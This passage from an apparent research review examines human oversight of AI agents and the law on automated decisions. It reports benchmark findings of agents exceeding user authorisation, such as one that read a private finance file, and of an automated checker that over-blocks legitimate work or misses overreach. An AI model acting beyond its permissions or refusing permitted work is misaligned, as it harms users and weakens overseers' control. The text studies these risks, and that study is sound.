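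As people do less of the work themselves, they get less practice at the skills they need to spot errors. Mitchell and colleagues add a problem that the factories Bainbridge described didn't have. If a developer trains the agent on users' approvals, a tired user who approves anything fluent teaches it to produce fluent work. The next version would then be harder to check, without anyone intending it.

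Some evidence supports each part of this argument except the training loop, which Mitchell and colleagues present as a possibility. None of the studies they describe tracks agents' overseers for long enough to show the whole decline. Some of the evidence for lost ability comes from blog posts and other personal accounts, and a study of brain activity during essay writing is weak evidence of whether someone can catch a bad database command.

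Their remedies fall into six groups. The evidence column below draws on the experiments already described as well as on their paper.

| Remedy | Example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Make the person think first | The overseer records their own view before seeing the agent's | Can reduce over-reliance, but users may dislike it, and the diagnosis trial described earlier found no clear benefit from the order |
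| Save attention for important decisions | The agent presents a batch of related changes for one review | Plausible, but little direct evidence with agents |
| Monitor the overseer | Managers plant known errors and count how many the person catches | Can reveal a decline, but doesn't prevent it |
| Train people | Overseers regularly do the task without AI | Training about automation bias helped students, but simple practice with automation doesn't cure complacency |
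| Change the schedule | People take breaks and alternate between assisted and unassisted work | An experiment on monitoring supports alternation |
| Change the job | Employers reward careful review over speed | Pilots who felt accountable made fewer errors, but imposing accountability had no significant effect |

In a 1996 experiment on alternation, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy found that people were better at noticing automation failures after they had taken the task back for a while. This is encouraging because it directly tested a remedy for poor monitoring, though only over the length of one experiment rather than years of work.

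Planting errors in an agent's work would at least let an organisation check whether its overseers are getting worse. Suppose a bank plants ten errors a week and investigates if the overseer misses three or more. An overseer who catches 90 per cent of errors would trigger an investigation in about 7 per cent of weeks, and one who catches 60 per cent would do so in about 83 per cent. The planted errors have to resemble real ones, and the bank has to remove them before they take effect. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is also workplace surveillance, and that people may learn to satisfy the measure. If managers track how long each review takes, for example, an overseer can leave the window open while doing something else.

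Mitchell and colleagues recommend using several remedies together, but nobody has yet tested the full combination. They also answer three objections, the first of which is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine only returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise actions in a long plan that is already under way. This difference is real, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt. Long-term studies would be better evidence than current complaints.

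The second objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but point out that a tired person may not read an explanation and that a wrong one can mislead the reader. The reanalysis of feedback and explanations gives this reply some support.

The third objection is that well-aligned agents will make human oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues answer that agents will still fail in unfamiliar situations and when users want conflicting things. The pooled experiments are some evidence against their position, because people tended to reduce accuracy when the AI performed better than they did. However, an overseer who lowers accuracy can still be worth having if a few errors are very harmful.

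Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which ten are harmful and cost 1,000 each. An overseer reviews every action and catches five of the harmful ones, but also wrongly stops 100 good ones at a cost of 10 each. The number of mistakes rises from 10 to 105, while their total cost falls from 10,000 to 6,000. The 4,000 saved exceeds the cost of the reviews only if each review costs less than 0.40. If the overseer's skill fades until they catch only one harmful action while still wrongly stopping 100 good ones, oversight saves nothing even if the reviews are free.

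## When should an AI agent ask before it acts?

An AI agent can have three reasons to stop before acting. Suppose a user asks it to clear the old drafts out of a folder. If the folder contains two files called "final report", the agent lacks a fact, and it should ask which one is the draft. If it knows which file is the draft but the user never mentioned permanent deletion, it may lack permission. If a court has ordered the user to keep the file, deleting it is wrong, and the agent should refuse even if the user says yes.

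Greater confidence can resolve an agent's uncertainty about the facts, but it does not give the agent permission to act. An agent can be 99.9 per cent sure which file is the draft and still not have the user's permission to delete it. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) gives the example of a customer-service agent that may issue a refund while its delegation is active but not after someone has revoked it, even if the customer, the amount and the tool are the same.

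Under Horvitz's thresholds, an agent asks to find out what the user wants, so an agent that is sure enough never asks. Predicting that the user would agree is not the same as having permission, though it may be good enough for choosing which folder to save a file in. A bank clerk who is sure the manager would approve a loan still has to get the signature. Pochampally and colleagues found that the students who objected to an agent's unapproved email to a professor mostly rated the email itself as adequate or good. It seems safer for an agent to check first whether a rule forbids the action, then whether it has permission, and only then whether it is sure enough of the facts.

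### DelegationBench

*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested whether models make these distinctions. Each of 156 short scenarios gives an instruction, some context and one proposed action. The model can act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact, or refuse. Ten models from five families judged every scenario five times.

The most informative part is a set of 48 matched pairs of scenarios, 12 for each of four features. The scenarios in each pair are meant to differ in only one feature.

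| Feature | What changes | Change in how often models chose to act, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The user asks the agent to move a meeting, or only to look for clashes | −78 to −100 |
| Stakes | A mistake would cost little, or a lot | 0 to −65 |
| Reversibility | The file goes to the Trash for 30 days, or disappears for good | −17 to −63 |
| Visibility | Only the user sees the result, or other people do too | +2 to −17 |

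Every model became much less willing to act when the user hadn't asked for the action. The human annotators were less strict. In 8 of the 12 cases outside the user's request, most of them would still have let the agent act. Whether other people would see the result had little effect on the models. That is worrying if the students' reaction to the email is typical, though the email also couldn't be taken back, which may explain some of their reaction.

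The figures for stakes and reversibility are rough because 13 of those 24 pairs also changed something else. When Pochampally left those pairs out, the effect of higher stakes on GPT-5.6 Sol shrank from 42 points to 12, while the effect on Claude Opus 4.8 grew to 100.

Many evaluations instead report how often a model agrees with human labels, but a system can score well on that measure while ignoring most of what should matter. Pochampally showed this with a keyword rule that asks for a fact if the text contains one of 15 phrases about missing information, asks for permission if the text contains one of 14 risky words outside the user's instruction, and otherwise acts. The rule matched the annotators' labels on 69 per cent of scenarios, more often than eight of the ten models did. But its decision changed in only 9 of the 48 matched pairs, whereas the models' choices moved in the expected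 direction in 22 to 34. Pochampally wrote the rule after seeing the scenarios, so its score doesn't show that keywords would work elsewhere.

The labels are also an unreliable standard. They came from three computer science students with experience of AI, who can't represent what most users would permit. The students were unanimous on 79 scenarios, split two to one on 70 and had no majority on seven. Each agreed with the other two on only 74 to 80 per cent of scenarios, so the best model's 73 per cent may be close to the highest score anyone could expect. Almost all the majority labels were "act" or "ask for permission". Only eight were "ask for a fact" and one was "refuse", too few to compare how well models handle those responses.

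The models differ greatly in which mistakes they make, judged by the annotators' labels. GPT-5.6 Sol acted in 55 per cent of the cases where most annotators would have stopped, compared with 20 per cent for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite held back in 29 per cent of the cases where the annotators would have acted, compared with 19 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

A model's answers also depend on how the question is presented. Pochampally presented 48 of the scenarios in five equivalent formats, for example with the four options in a different order. The share of cases in which a model chose to act varied by 4 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.8 and by 53 for GPT-OSS-20B.

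Pochampally then gave the models the same 48 scenarios as tasks to carry out with simulated tools. Every model asked the user less often than it had when judging a proposed action. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite asked in 47.5 per cent of its judgements but ended only 4.2 per cent of the tasks with a question. The models could always ask during the tasks, but nobody showed them a proposed action or mentioned permission. Perhaps being asked whether an action should go ahead makes a model more cautious, though the two tests differed in too many ways to be sure. Either way, a developer who only questions an agent about its behaviour will probably overestimate how often it checks with users.

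When a task did end with a question, Pochampally replied "Yes, go ahead with that action." The models then went ahead in 117 of 120 cases where they had simply asked for permission. They went ahead in only 75 per cent of cases where they had asked for both permission and a missing fact, and in a third of cases where they had asked about timing. A "yes" doesn't answer "Shall I send it, and should it go today or tomorrow?", so an agent should ask for facts and permission separately.

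The models did much better when a written policy settled each case. Pochampally tested three of them this way, and they were right 97 to 100 per cent of the time, averaged over cases where they should act and cases where they should ask. All six errors were unnecessary questions. The models also got all 17 decisions right in a set of retail customer-service tasks. Their trouble with the ambiguous scenarios therefore seems to come from not knowing what the user permits rather than from being unable to follow rules.

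A study of coding agents supports writing down the rules for what an agent may do. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) examined automated checkers that approve or block an agent's actions. When the checkers had only the users' original requests, they missed 67 to 92 per cent of 132 actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. After the researchers added the missing rules, the checkers missed 8 to 26 per cent and also blocked fewer legitimate actions. In 384 new runs with the rules included, the agents didn't propose any action outside them. However, users can write rules only for actions they have thought of, and agents often do things people didn't expect.

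### How often agents exceed their authority

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured what agents do when nothing stops them in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*. Their test, AuthorizationBench, contains 286 tasks developed from 44 documented cases in which an agent did more than its user had authorised. In each task, the agent can take an unauthorised action but can finish without it. The researchers tested four models, each at two levels of reasoning effort and in three harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools).

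The agents took an unauthorised action in 19.2 per cent of 6,864 runs, and the rate ranged from 10.5 to 26.6 per cent across combinations of model, effort and harness. In one run, a user asked for this quarter's target figure, which was in the agent's working folder. The agent searched the user's home directory, read a private finance file and never finished the task.

In 19.1 per cent of completed runs, the agent also took an unauthorised action, so finishing the task didn't show that it had stayed within its authority. More reasoning didn't help, with rates of 19.3 per cent at low effort and 19.1 per cent at high effort. The agents overstepped about as often when the action did direct harm as when it didn't. A test that counts only harmful results would miss an agent that deletes a few worthless emails after its user asked only for suggestions.

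Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0 per cent of runs, compared with 21.6 per cent for agents that didn't. The association remained after the researchers adjusted for the model, harness, effort and subject of the task. This association doesn't prove that asking prevents overstepping, because agents may ask more often when the limit is obvious. The simulated user also refused every unauthorised proposal, whereas a busy person might approve some.

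The 19.2 per cent is not an estimate for everyday use. Zhang and colleagues built their tasks from known failures and added pressures that make an agent more likely to overstep, so ordinary tasks may produce fewer violations. But they counted only the unauthorised actions they had listed in advance, and most tasks were short, which gave the agent fewer chances to overstep than hours of work would.

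### Which decisions people want to keep

Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI. Each person considered nine everyday tasks, each from a different area of life, and rated how much of each task they would want an AI to do if it could do all of it, from 0 (none) to 4 (everything).

| Area | Average | Wanted AI to do everything | Wanted AI to do nothing |
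|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | 2.40 | 21% | 10% |
| Personal finance | 2.07 | 17% | 19% |
| Medicine and physical health | 1.95 | 10% | Not given |
| Mental health and emotional support | 1.51 | 10% | 32% |

Communication came second with an average of 2.37, and 25 per cent of people wanted the AI to do all of it, the highest share for any area. This may be consistent with the students' dislike of unapproved emails, because someone can want an agent to write and send a message and still want to read it first. The scale didn't separate people who wanted that from people who wanted the agent to send messages without approval.

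Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often want AI to do much of the work while they keep the final decision. In one written answer, for example, a person wanted an AI to find an appointment time but get their approval before confirming it. The evidence that people want the final decision is weaker, since only 8.8 per cent of the written answers explicitly mentioned review, approval or a final say. People may have taken approval for granted, because the question asked how the AI should do the task and didn't mention oversight.

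Trust in the AI was the strongest predictor of how much people would delegate. Concern about privacy made no difference once the researchers had accounted for trust and other factors. Respondents were answering about imagined agents, and 62 per cent of them had a positive view of AI, so the survey may overstate how much other people would delegate.

### Ways to get permission and limit damage

Wang and colleagues note that people who deploy agents often have to choose between approving every step and seeing only the finished result. Designers can offer several arrangements in between.

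| Design | What it protects against | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Preview of the exact result | A reasonable action with a mistake in it, such as a wrong date in an email | The user skims it |
| Approval of a plan | A long job with the wrong aim or method | The agent meets something the plan didn't cover |
| Approval of each action | A single step the user wouldn't allow | The user gets tired and approves everything |
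| Undo period | A mistake that someone notices soon | Nobody looks, or another person has already seen the result |
| Spending limit | A large loss | Many small purchases add up |
| Standing permission | Repeated questions about routine actions | The permission covers more than the user realised |
| Absolute prohibition | A rare disaster, even if the agent thinks it has consent | It also blocks a legitimate exception |

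A preview gives the user more to judge than a bare approval prompt does. If an agent only asks "Send this email to your professor?", the user can't see that the second paragraph has the wrong date. In the student study, 15 of the 20 participants asked for better previews and 13 for stronger confirmation prompts.

Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* explains how plan approval works in Claude Code, the company's programming agent. In plan mode, the agent reads files and writes a plan, but normally can't edit the user's code until the user approves the plan. The user can rewrite the plan, send it back, or approve it and choose whether to review each edit as well. One decision can cover dozens of steps, so it is reasonable for the user to spend some time on it.

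If the user is away, an action with an undo period still goes through, while one that needs approval does not. Thirty days in the Trash is long enough for most people to notice a missing file, but a 30-second delay before an email is sent helps only someone who is watching.

A spending limit works even when nobody can tell in advance which purchases are mistakes. It has to cover the total as well as each purchase, because an agent that may spend up to 50 at a time can still spend 5,000 in 100 purchases.

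Standing permissions save the most interruptions. A user might tell an agent always to ask before sending an email, never to ask before searching files, and to ask once about saving files and remember the answer. But people tend to grant too much. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026 about half of active command-line users had written a standing permission for commands. Many of these let the agent run any Python program, which could do almost anything, including delete the user's files.

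A prohibition works best in the software's settings. A Claude Code user can write "don't push" in the conversation, and the automated check will then block the agent from uploading code to a shared repository. But the check rereads the conversation each time, so the instruction can disappear when the software condenses a long conversation. A prohibition in the settings stays in force whichever mode the user chooses. Removing the agent's access is stricter still. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, favours running agents without the data or tools they would need to do harm.

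### People and an automated check in Claude Code

Before March 2026, Claude Code asked the user by default before every file change and command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Anthropic then introduced "auto mode", in which a second AI model checks the agent's riskier actions in place of the user. In August, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans.

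Users had been approving 97 per cent of the permission prompts, but most of the commands were probably safe. To find out whether people would notice a dangerous one, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through, the software replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did not run anything dangerous. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured.

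According to Anthropic's figures, the testers rejected 13.6 per cent of the dangerous commands, while the automated check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed the command |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

If a command had needed approval from both these testers and the check, 943 of the 1,053 would have failed, only six more than with the check alone.

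The testers rejected about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed the same. Fatigue was only part of the problem. Even fresh testers approved about five dangerous commands in six, so showing them fewer prompts wouldn't have been enough.

Ordinary users seem to pay more attention to plans than to requests to take a single action. They reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presents and 3 per cent of those requests. But people may reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach, which is a less likely reason to reject a single command. A better test would be to hide a dangerous step in a plan and count how many people catch it.

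#### When the check returns a case to the user

The check skips file reads and most edits inside the project folder, partly because programmers can usually inspect and reverse those edits. For other actions, it reads the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive excuse can't influence it. At Anthropic, the check stopped an agent that tried to publish a report on a public code-sharing site after failing to upload it to an internal drive.

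When the check blocks an action, the agent first looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to showing approval prompts, and automatic checking resumes once the user approves the action. The user can also open a list of recent blocks and approve one by hand. If nobody is available to ask, the agent skips the blocked action and carries on with the rest of its work. The check should never approve certain actions, such as sending code or passwords outside the organisation. To allow one, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

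Like the agents it supervises, the check can misjudge what a user has permitted. In a March test described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, it missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what users wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user who tells an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

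#### What the comparison leaves open

The experiment's main strengths are that the right answers were known and that people and the check were tested on the same commands. But the testers weren't working on their own projects, and someone who could lose a year of work might read more carefully. The dangerous commands were also obvious, whereas many real problems depend on what the user meant.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged, and had a model grade the harm in each. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with the automated check. This supports the experiment's result, but users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. If the safety system flags more harmless sessions in one mode than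 in the other, that would also distort the comparison.

The August experiment didn't measure wrongly blocked actions either. That matters because a check that blocked every command would stop all the dangerous ones but be useless. The best evidence on wrongly blocked actions is from Anthropic's March test, in which the check blocked 0.4 per cent of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 from the company's employees.

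If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, the March and August figures together suggest that the check would stop about nine of the ten dangerous actions in 10,000 and wrongly block about 40 harmless ones. Fewer than one block in five would be correct. The check may still be worthwhile, since the agent can often find another way after a wrong block, while approving 10,000 actions by hand at five seconds each would take about 14 hours. This estimate is rough because the two tests used different versions of the check and different kinds of command.

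Adding more checks can block many more legitimate requests than wrong ones. *Same Operation, Different Permission* reports a test in which a second automated reviewer prevented one wrong approval but vetoed 171 legitimate requests. It warns that people who meet too many false refusals may turn the protection off or grant broader permissions.

Willison agrees that the check is better than constant approval prompts, but says it would still let through 11 per cent of the dangerous commands. Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and acknowledged in March that the check may be worse for anyone who already reviews every action carefully.

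On 22 October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans the following week. The published comparison covers only Claude Code, where a programmer can often restore an earlier version of a file. An agent that works with someone's email or calendar can make mistakes that other people see immediately, and nobody has published a similar comparison for agents that do this work.

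## Where does the law draw the line between advice and decision?

Approval prompts show that a person can be formally in charge of a decision without really examining it. This matters because several laws treat software more leniently if a person makes the final decision.

Suppose a lender's software recommends approving 900 of 1,000 loan applications and rejecting the other 100. A reviewer makes every final decision and accepts 98 per cent of the recommendations. By the default-outcome test, the software only advises, because nothing happens to an application until the reviewer acts. Some laws also classify the software as advisory, some probably don't, and under others the distinction makes no difference.

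### US medical software

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. Since 2016, US law has exempted some software that helps clinicians make decisions. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exemption, which has four conditions:

1. The software doesn't acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or signals from equipment such as heart monitors and glucose sensors.
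2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's diagnosis or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

An acting system can't meet these conditions, because it doesn't leave the decision to a professional. But many advisory systems fail them too. The AI in the Swedish mammography trial would fail because it analyses images, even though a radiologist read every mammogram. Software that recommends an insulin dose to a patient would fail because its user isn't a health professional.

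In January 2026, the FDA relaxed its position on software that gives a single recommendation. According to the law firm Covington, the 2022 guidance seemed to require a list of options even when only one made clinical sense. The FDA now says it won't enforce device rules against software that recommends one option if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. For example, a program may recommend a specific antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics.

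Another law firm's analysis, Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, says that such software can now count as "non-device". But the FDA's wording changes only how the agency plans to enforce the law, not its view of what the law covers, so a developer has less protection than a true exemption would give. Covington also points out that the FDA doesn't explain how to tell when only one option is appropriate.

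The old preference for lists was weak protection because the FDA accepts ranked lists, and a doctor who always picks the first option relies on the software as much as one who receives a single recommendation.

The FDA also changed its reason for regulating software used in urgent decisions. In 2022, it treated urgency as a reason software failed the third condition, which covers supporting or giving recommendations. Critics objected that the law doesn't mention urgency in that condition. The FDA now considers urgency under the requirement for independent review, because a clinician in a hurry is unlikely to have time to check the basis for a recommendation. Covington expects much the same result in practice.

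The FDA doesn't intend to enforce device rules against software that estimates a patient's risk of future heart problems from their weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. It does intend to regulate software with the same functions that predicts a heart problem in the next 24 hours. Both programs only advise, but a doctor planning long-term treatment has time to look up the evidence, while a doctor whose patient may have a heart attack within a day has to decide quickly.

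Similarly, the FDA won't enforce device rules against software that recommends either conservative treatment or a surgeon for chronic back pain, but it will regulate software that does the same for back pain after an injury, when the patient may need immediate treatment. The guidance doesn't specify how much time makes a decision non-urgent, so a developer whose software predicts problems over the next week has to guess whether the FDA will regulate it.

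The FDA's reasoning relies partly on automation bias. The agency explains that urgency makes people more likely to over-rely on software because they can't adequately consider other information (quoted in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance*, 2026). Cooley objects that the FDA supports this concern with only one article, published by an aerospace institute in 2004. That is thin support, but newer evidence is consistent with this concern. In the pathology experiment described earlier, time pressure increased the AI's influence on experts.

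The doctor must be able to see the basis for the software's recommendation, as well as have enough time to review it. In one FDA example, a program suggests follow-up options after a routine mammogram, using the radiologist's report and the patient's record. It isn't for urgent use, and its makers disclose that they trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 sites. The FDA would still regulate it, because the doctor can't find out which information it used, how well the training data represent the doctor's own patients, or what most influenced the recommendation.

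The exemption therefore depends on whether a doctor could check the software's advice, not on evidence that doctors do check it or catch its mistakes.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to decisions about people in many fields. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The automatic refusal of an online credit application is a standard example.

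An organisation may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

The word "solely" creates a loophole, since a company could pay someone to click "confirm". In 2018, Europe's data protection authorities tried to close it with guidelines that reject token human involvement. Under the guidelines, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data.

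#### The SCHUFA judgment

A company that sells scores could still argue that its customers make the decisions, even when, as in the case left open at the start, a bank automatically follows its fraud scores. The EU's Court of Justice considered a similar arrangement in 2023 (case C-634/21). A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor credit score from SCHUFA, a German company. When the applicant asked how the score had been calculated, SCHUFA explained its method only in general terms and argued that it merely supplied information to lenders, who made the decisions.

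The court ruled that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. It relied on the German court's finding that a poor score led to refusal in almost every case.

The court was concerned about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant would have to ask the lender for an explanation, and the lender usually doesn't know how the score works. SCHUFA does know, but the rules on automated decisions wouldn't require it to explain.

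As with the default-outcome test, the classification depended on what happened later in the process, but the court applied it to the score itself. A scoring company's legal duties can therefore depend on how its customers use the score, which the company may not know.

The judgment sets no percentage of refusals at which a lender counts as drawing strongly on a score. A lender that refuses 99 per cent of applicants with poor scores probably meets the test. The result is less clear for a lender that refuses 60 per cent of them after checking their income and savings.

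#### Has Article 22 changed?

Article 22 of the GDPR had not changed by 17 November 2026, when *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) still described the EU's planned changes to the regulation as proposals. Under these proposals, which the European Commission had published a year earlier, Article 22 would list the circumstances in which organisations may fully automate a decision. It would also let them rely on a contract to justify automation even if a person could have made the decision.

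The digital rights network EDRi (2026) objected that Article 22 would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. A few months into 2026, a compromise draft came from the Council, which represents the member states. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), the compromise appeared to drop the changes to the structure of Article 22.

The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October. But negotiations on the final text couldn't begin because the European Parliament had not yet adopted its own position (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*).

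### The EU AI Act

Annex III of the AI Act lists high-risk uses of AI that carry extra duties, including recruiting staff and judging whether someone is creditworthy. The Act excludes software that detects financial fraud from the credit category, so the bank's fraud model in the earlier examples would not be high-risk on that ground.

Article 6(3) exempts a system with a listed use if it doesn't pose a significant risk of harm, for example because it doesn't materially influence the outcome of a decision. The system must also fit at least one of four descriptions.

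| What the system does | Possible example at a lender |
|---|---|
| Performs a narrow procedural task | Sorts uploaded documents by type |
| Improves the result of work that a person has finished | Corrects the grammar in a decision letter |
| Detects changes in how people decide, without replacing or influencing their earlier assessment unless a person properly reviews it | Flags that a branch's decisions no longer fit its usual pattern |
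| Prepares for an assessment | Translates a foreign payslip |

The exemption does not cover systems that profile people. If such a system's use is on the list, it is always high-risk, whether or not it materially influences decisions. Profiling means using personal data automatically to evaluate someone, for example their finances, health or behaviour. A credit-scoring model does this, so the lender's software is high-risk however often the reviewer rejects its recommendations.

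The company that supplies a system first judges whether the system is exempt. It must write down its assessment before selling the system, and it must register the system in an EU database. The amendments in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) keep both duties but simplify the registration. The regulation also says that national authorities should be able to ask for the assessment.

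#### What the overseer must be able to do

Article 14 requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As appropriate to the system, the people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output in a particular case
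- stop the system safely.

Under Article 26, the lender must also choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The Act also requires logging and, for some biometric systems, a check by two people.

The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems apply whether the system advises or acts. Adding a person doesn't remove any of these duties, because the Act already requires human oversight. Under Article 22 of the GDPR, by contrast, a company can avoid the rules on automated decisions by involving a person meaningfully.

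Article 14 is vague about automation bias. A supplier could display a warning that people tend to over-trust software and claim that this makes overseers aware of the problem. But even trained pilots and doctors showed automation bias in the experiments described earlier. However, the Act also requires suppliers to manage risks and test their systems, so a supplier that relied only on a warning might have trouble defending that choice.

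#### The new dates

Most of these duties don't apply yet. Regulation 2026/1744, which the EU adopted in July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems.

| Type of system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as credit scoring and recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety-related AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

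The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) gives the new dates and explains that the delay was partly because the technical standards for high-risk systems weren't ready. The first of these standards, on quality management, came out in October 2026. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) criticises the amendments as "more cosmetic than real" for companies that face excessive demands.

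The regulation also clarifies that AI in a product counts as safety-related only if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. Software that only assists the user, automates a task or adds convenience doesn't count. By this definition, an AI alarm for low glucose and an AI system that stops an insulin pump would both be safety-related, though one advises and the other acts.

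### The UK and California

The UK kept the GDPR after it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with new rules, which took effect in February 2026. California's privacy regulator has also adopted rules on automated decision technology. They cover significant decisions about loans, housing, education, jobs and healthcare. Companies already using the technology for such decisions must comply by 1 January 2027.

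Both sets of rules depend on what the person in the process contributes.

| | UK | California |
|---|---|---|
| Basic test | "Meaningful human involvement" in taking the decision | Human involvement that meets three requirements |
| What the person must know | The Act doesn't specify | How to interpret the output and use it to decide |
| What the person must do | Take a meaningful part, with the extent of profiling as one consideration | Analyse the output and any other relevant information |
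| What the person must be able to do | The Act doesn't specify | Make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis |
| What follows if the test isn't met | The person affected can get information, give their view, obtain human intervention and contest the decision | Businesses must give notice, explain the technology on request and, with exceptions, let people opt out |

The UK's test is more flexible but harder to predict. The UK's data protection regulator partly clarifies it in guidance on AI. The regulator expects reviewers to weigh the recommendation against other factors, and to have the authority and competence to go against it. The government can also specify by regulation what does or doesn't count as meaningful involvement.

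Failing the test usually has milder consequences in the UK than in the EU. The UK now allows most fully automated decisions if the organisation provides the safeguards in the table. It keeps stricter limits for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity.

California's test is more precise, and a business can check whether it passes by asking what its reviewers know, read and have the power to change. However, a business that passes avoids the rules on automated decisions, even if the software's output is the main reason for almost every decision. An earlier draft of the rules would have covered technology whose output was a key factor in a person's decision, but the regulator removed that wording in 2025 after critics said the rules were too broad.

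Suppose a trained reviewer reads each loan application, has full authority to approve it and still refuses almost everyone with a poor credit score. In California, the reviewer's involvement is probably enough to keep the lender outside the rules. In the EU, the company that supplied the score may have made an automated decision, because the SCHUFA test depends on how strongly the lender relies on the score.

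### A reviewer who accepts 98 per cent

Two reviewers can have the same overall acceptance rate, each accepting 980 of the software's 1,000 recommendations, but treat its rejections very differently. That difference matters a great deal to applicants.

| | First reviewer | Second reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended approvals accepted, of 900 | 900 | 880 |
| Recommended rejections accepted, of 100 | 80 | 100 |
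| All recommendations accepted | 980 | 980 |

The first reviewer gives loans to one in five of the people the software would have rejected. The second rejects everyone the software would have rejected, as well as 20 people it would have approved. An applicant the software would reject therefore has a chance only with the first reviewer.

| Law | What the 98 per cent figure changes | What would settle the case |
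|---|---|---|
| FDA exemption, if a doctor accepts 98 per cent of a medical program's recommendations | Nothing | The program's purpose, and whether the doctor can review the basis for its advice |
| GDPR, software run by the lender | Raises doubt about whether the review is genuine | The reviewer's authority, competence and use of the relevant data |
| GDPR, score bought from another company | Suggests that the score may itself be a decision | How often a poor score leads to refusal |
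| AI Act | Nothing about the high-risk category, but it may be a sign of automation bias | The software profiles applicants, so it is high-risk |
| UK Act | Raises doubt about whether the review is meaningful | What the reviewer contributes, and how far the decision rests on profiling |
| California rules | Raises doubt about whether the reviewer analyses the output | Whether the reviewer meets all three requirements |

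The second reviewer's record on the score bought from another company looks much more like the SCHUFA case than the first reviewer's does. A regulator that looked only at the overall rate would miss this difference.

A regulator can also consider how long each decision takes. If the reviewer handles 1,000 applications in a 40-hour week, they average 2.4 minutes on each. That may be enough to confirm an obvious approval, but probably not to check an applicant's income and debts. Time alone doesn't measure the quality of the review, so a regulator should also find out whether the 20 reversals were right and whether the reviewer catches errors planted as a test.

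A legal limit on the acceptance rate would be a poor substitute. If the law barred reviewers from accepting more than 95 per cent of recommendations, each of these reviewers would have to reverse 30 more. If the software was right about those 30 people, all 30 reversals would be mistakes.

### Do oversight rules make bad systems look acceptable?

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, thinks rules like these can do harm. In 2022, Green examined 41 policies that called for people to oversee government algorithms and made two connected criticisms.

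Green's first criticism is that people can't reliably do what the policies expect of them. They follow wrong advice, override good advice and struggle to judge an algorithm's accuracy. Requiring "meaningful" oversight doesn't solve this, since nobody has shown that explanations or training reliably make people good at oversight.

Green also argues that the policies legitimise flawed systems. If officials believe a person will catch an algorithm's mistakes, they may accept one they would otherwise reject as too inaccurate or unfair. When it harms someone, the agency and the supplier can blame the person who was supposed to oversee it, although that person didn't choose the algorithm and may have had little chance of spotting the error.

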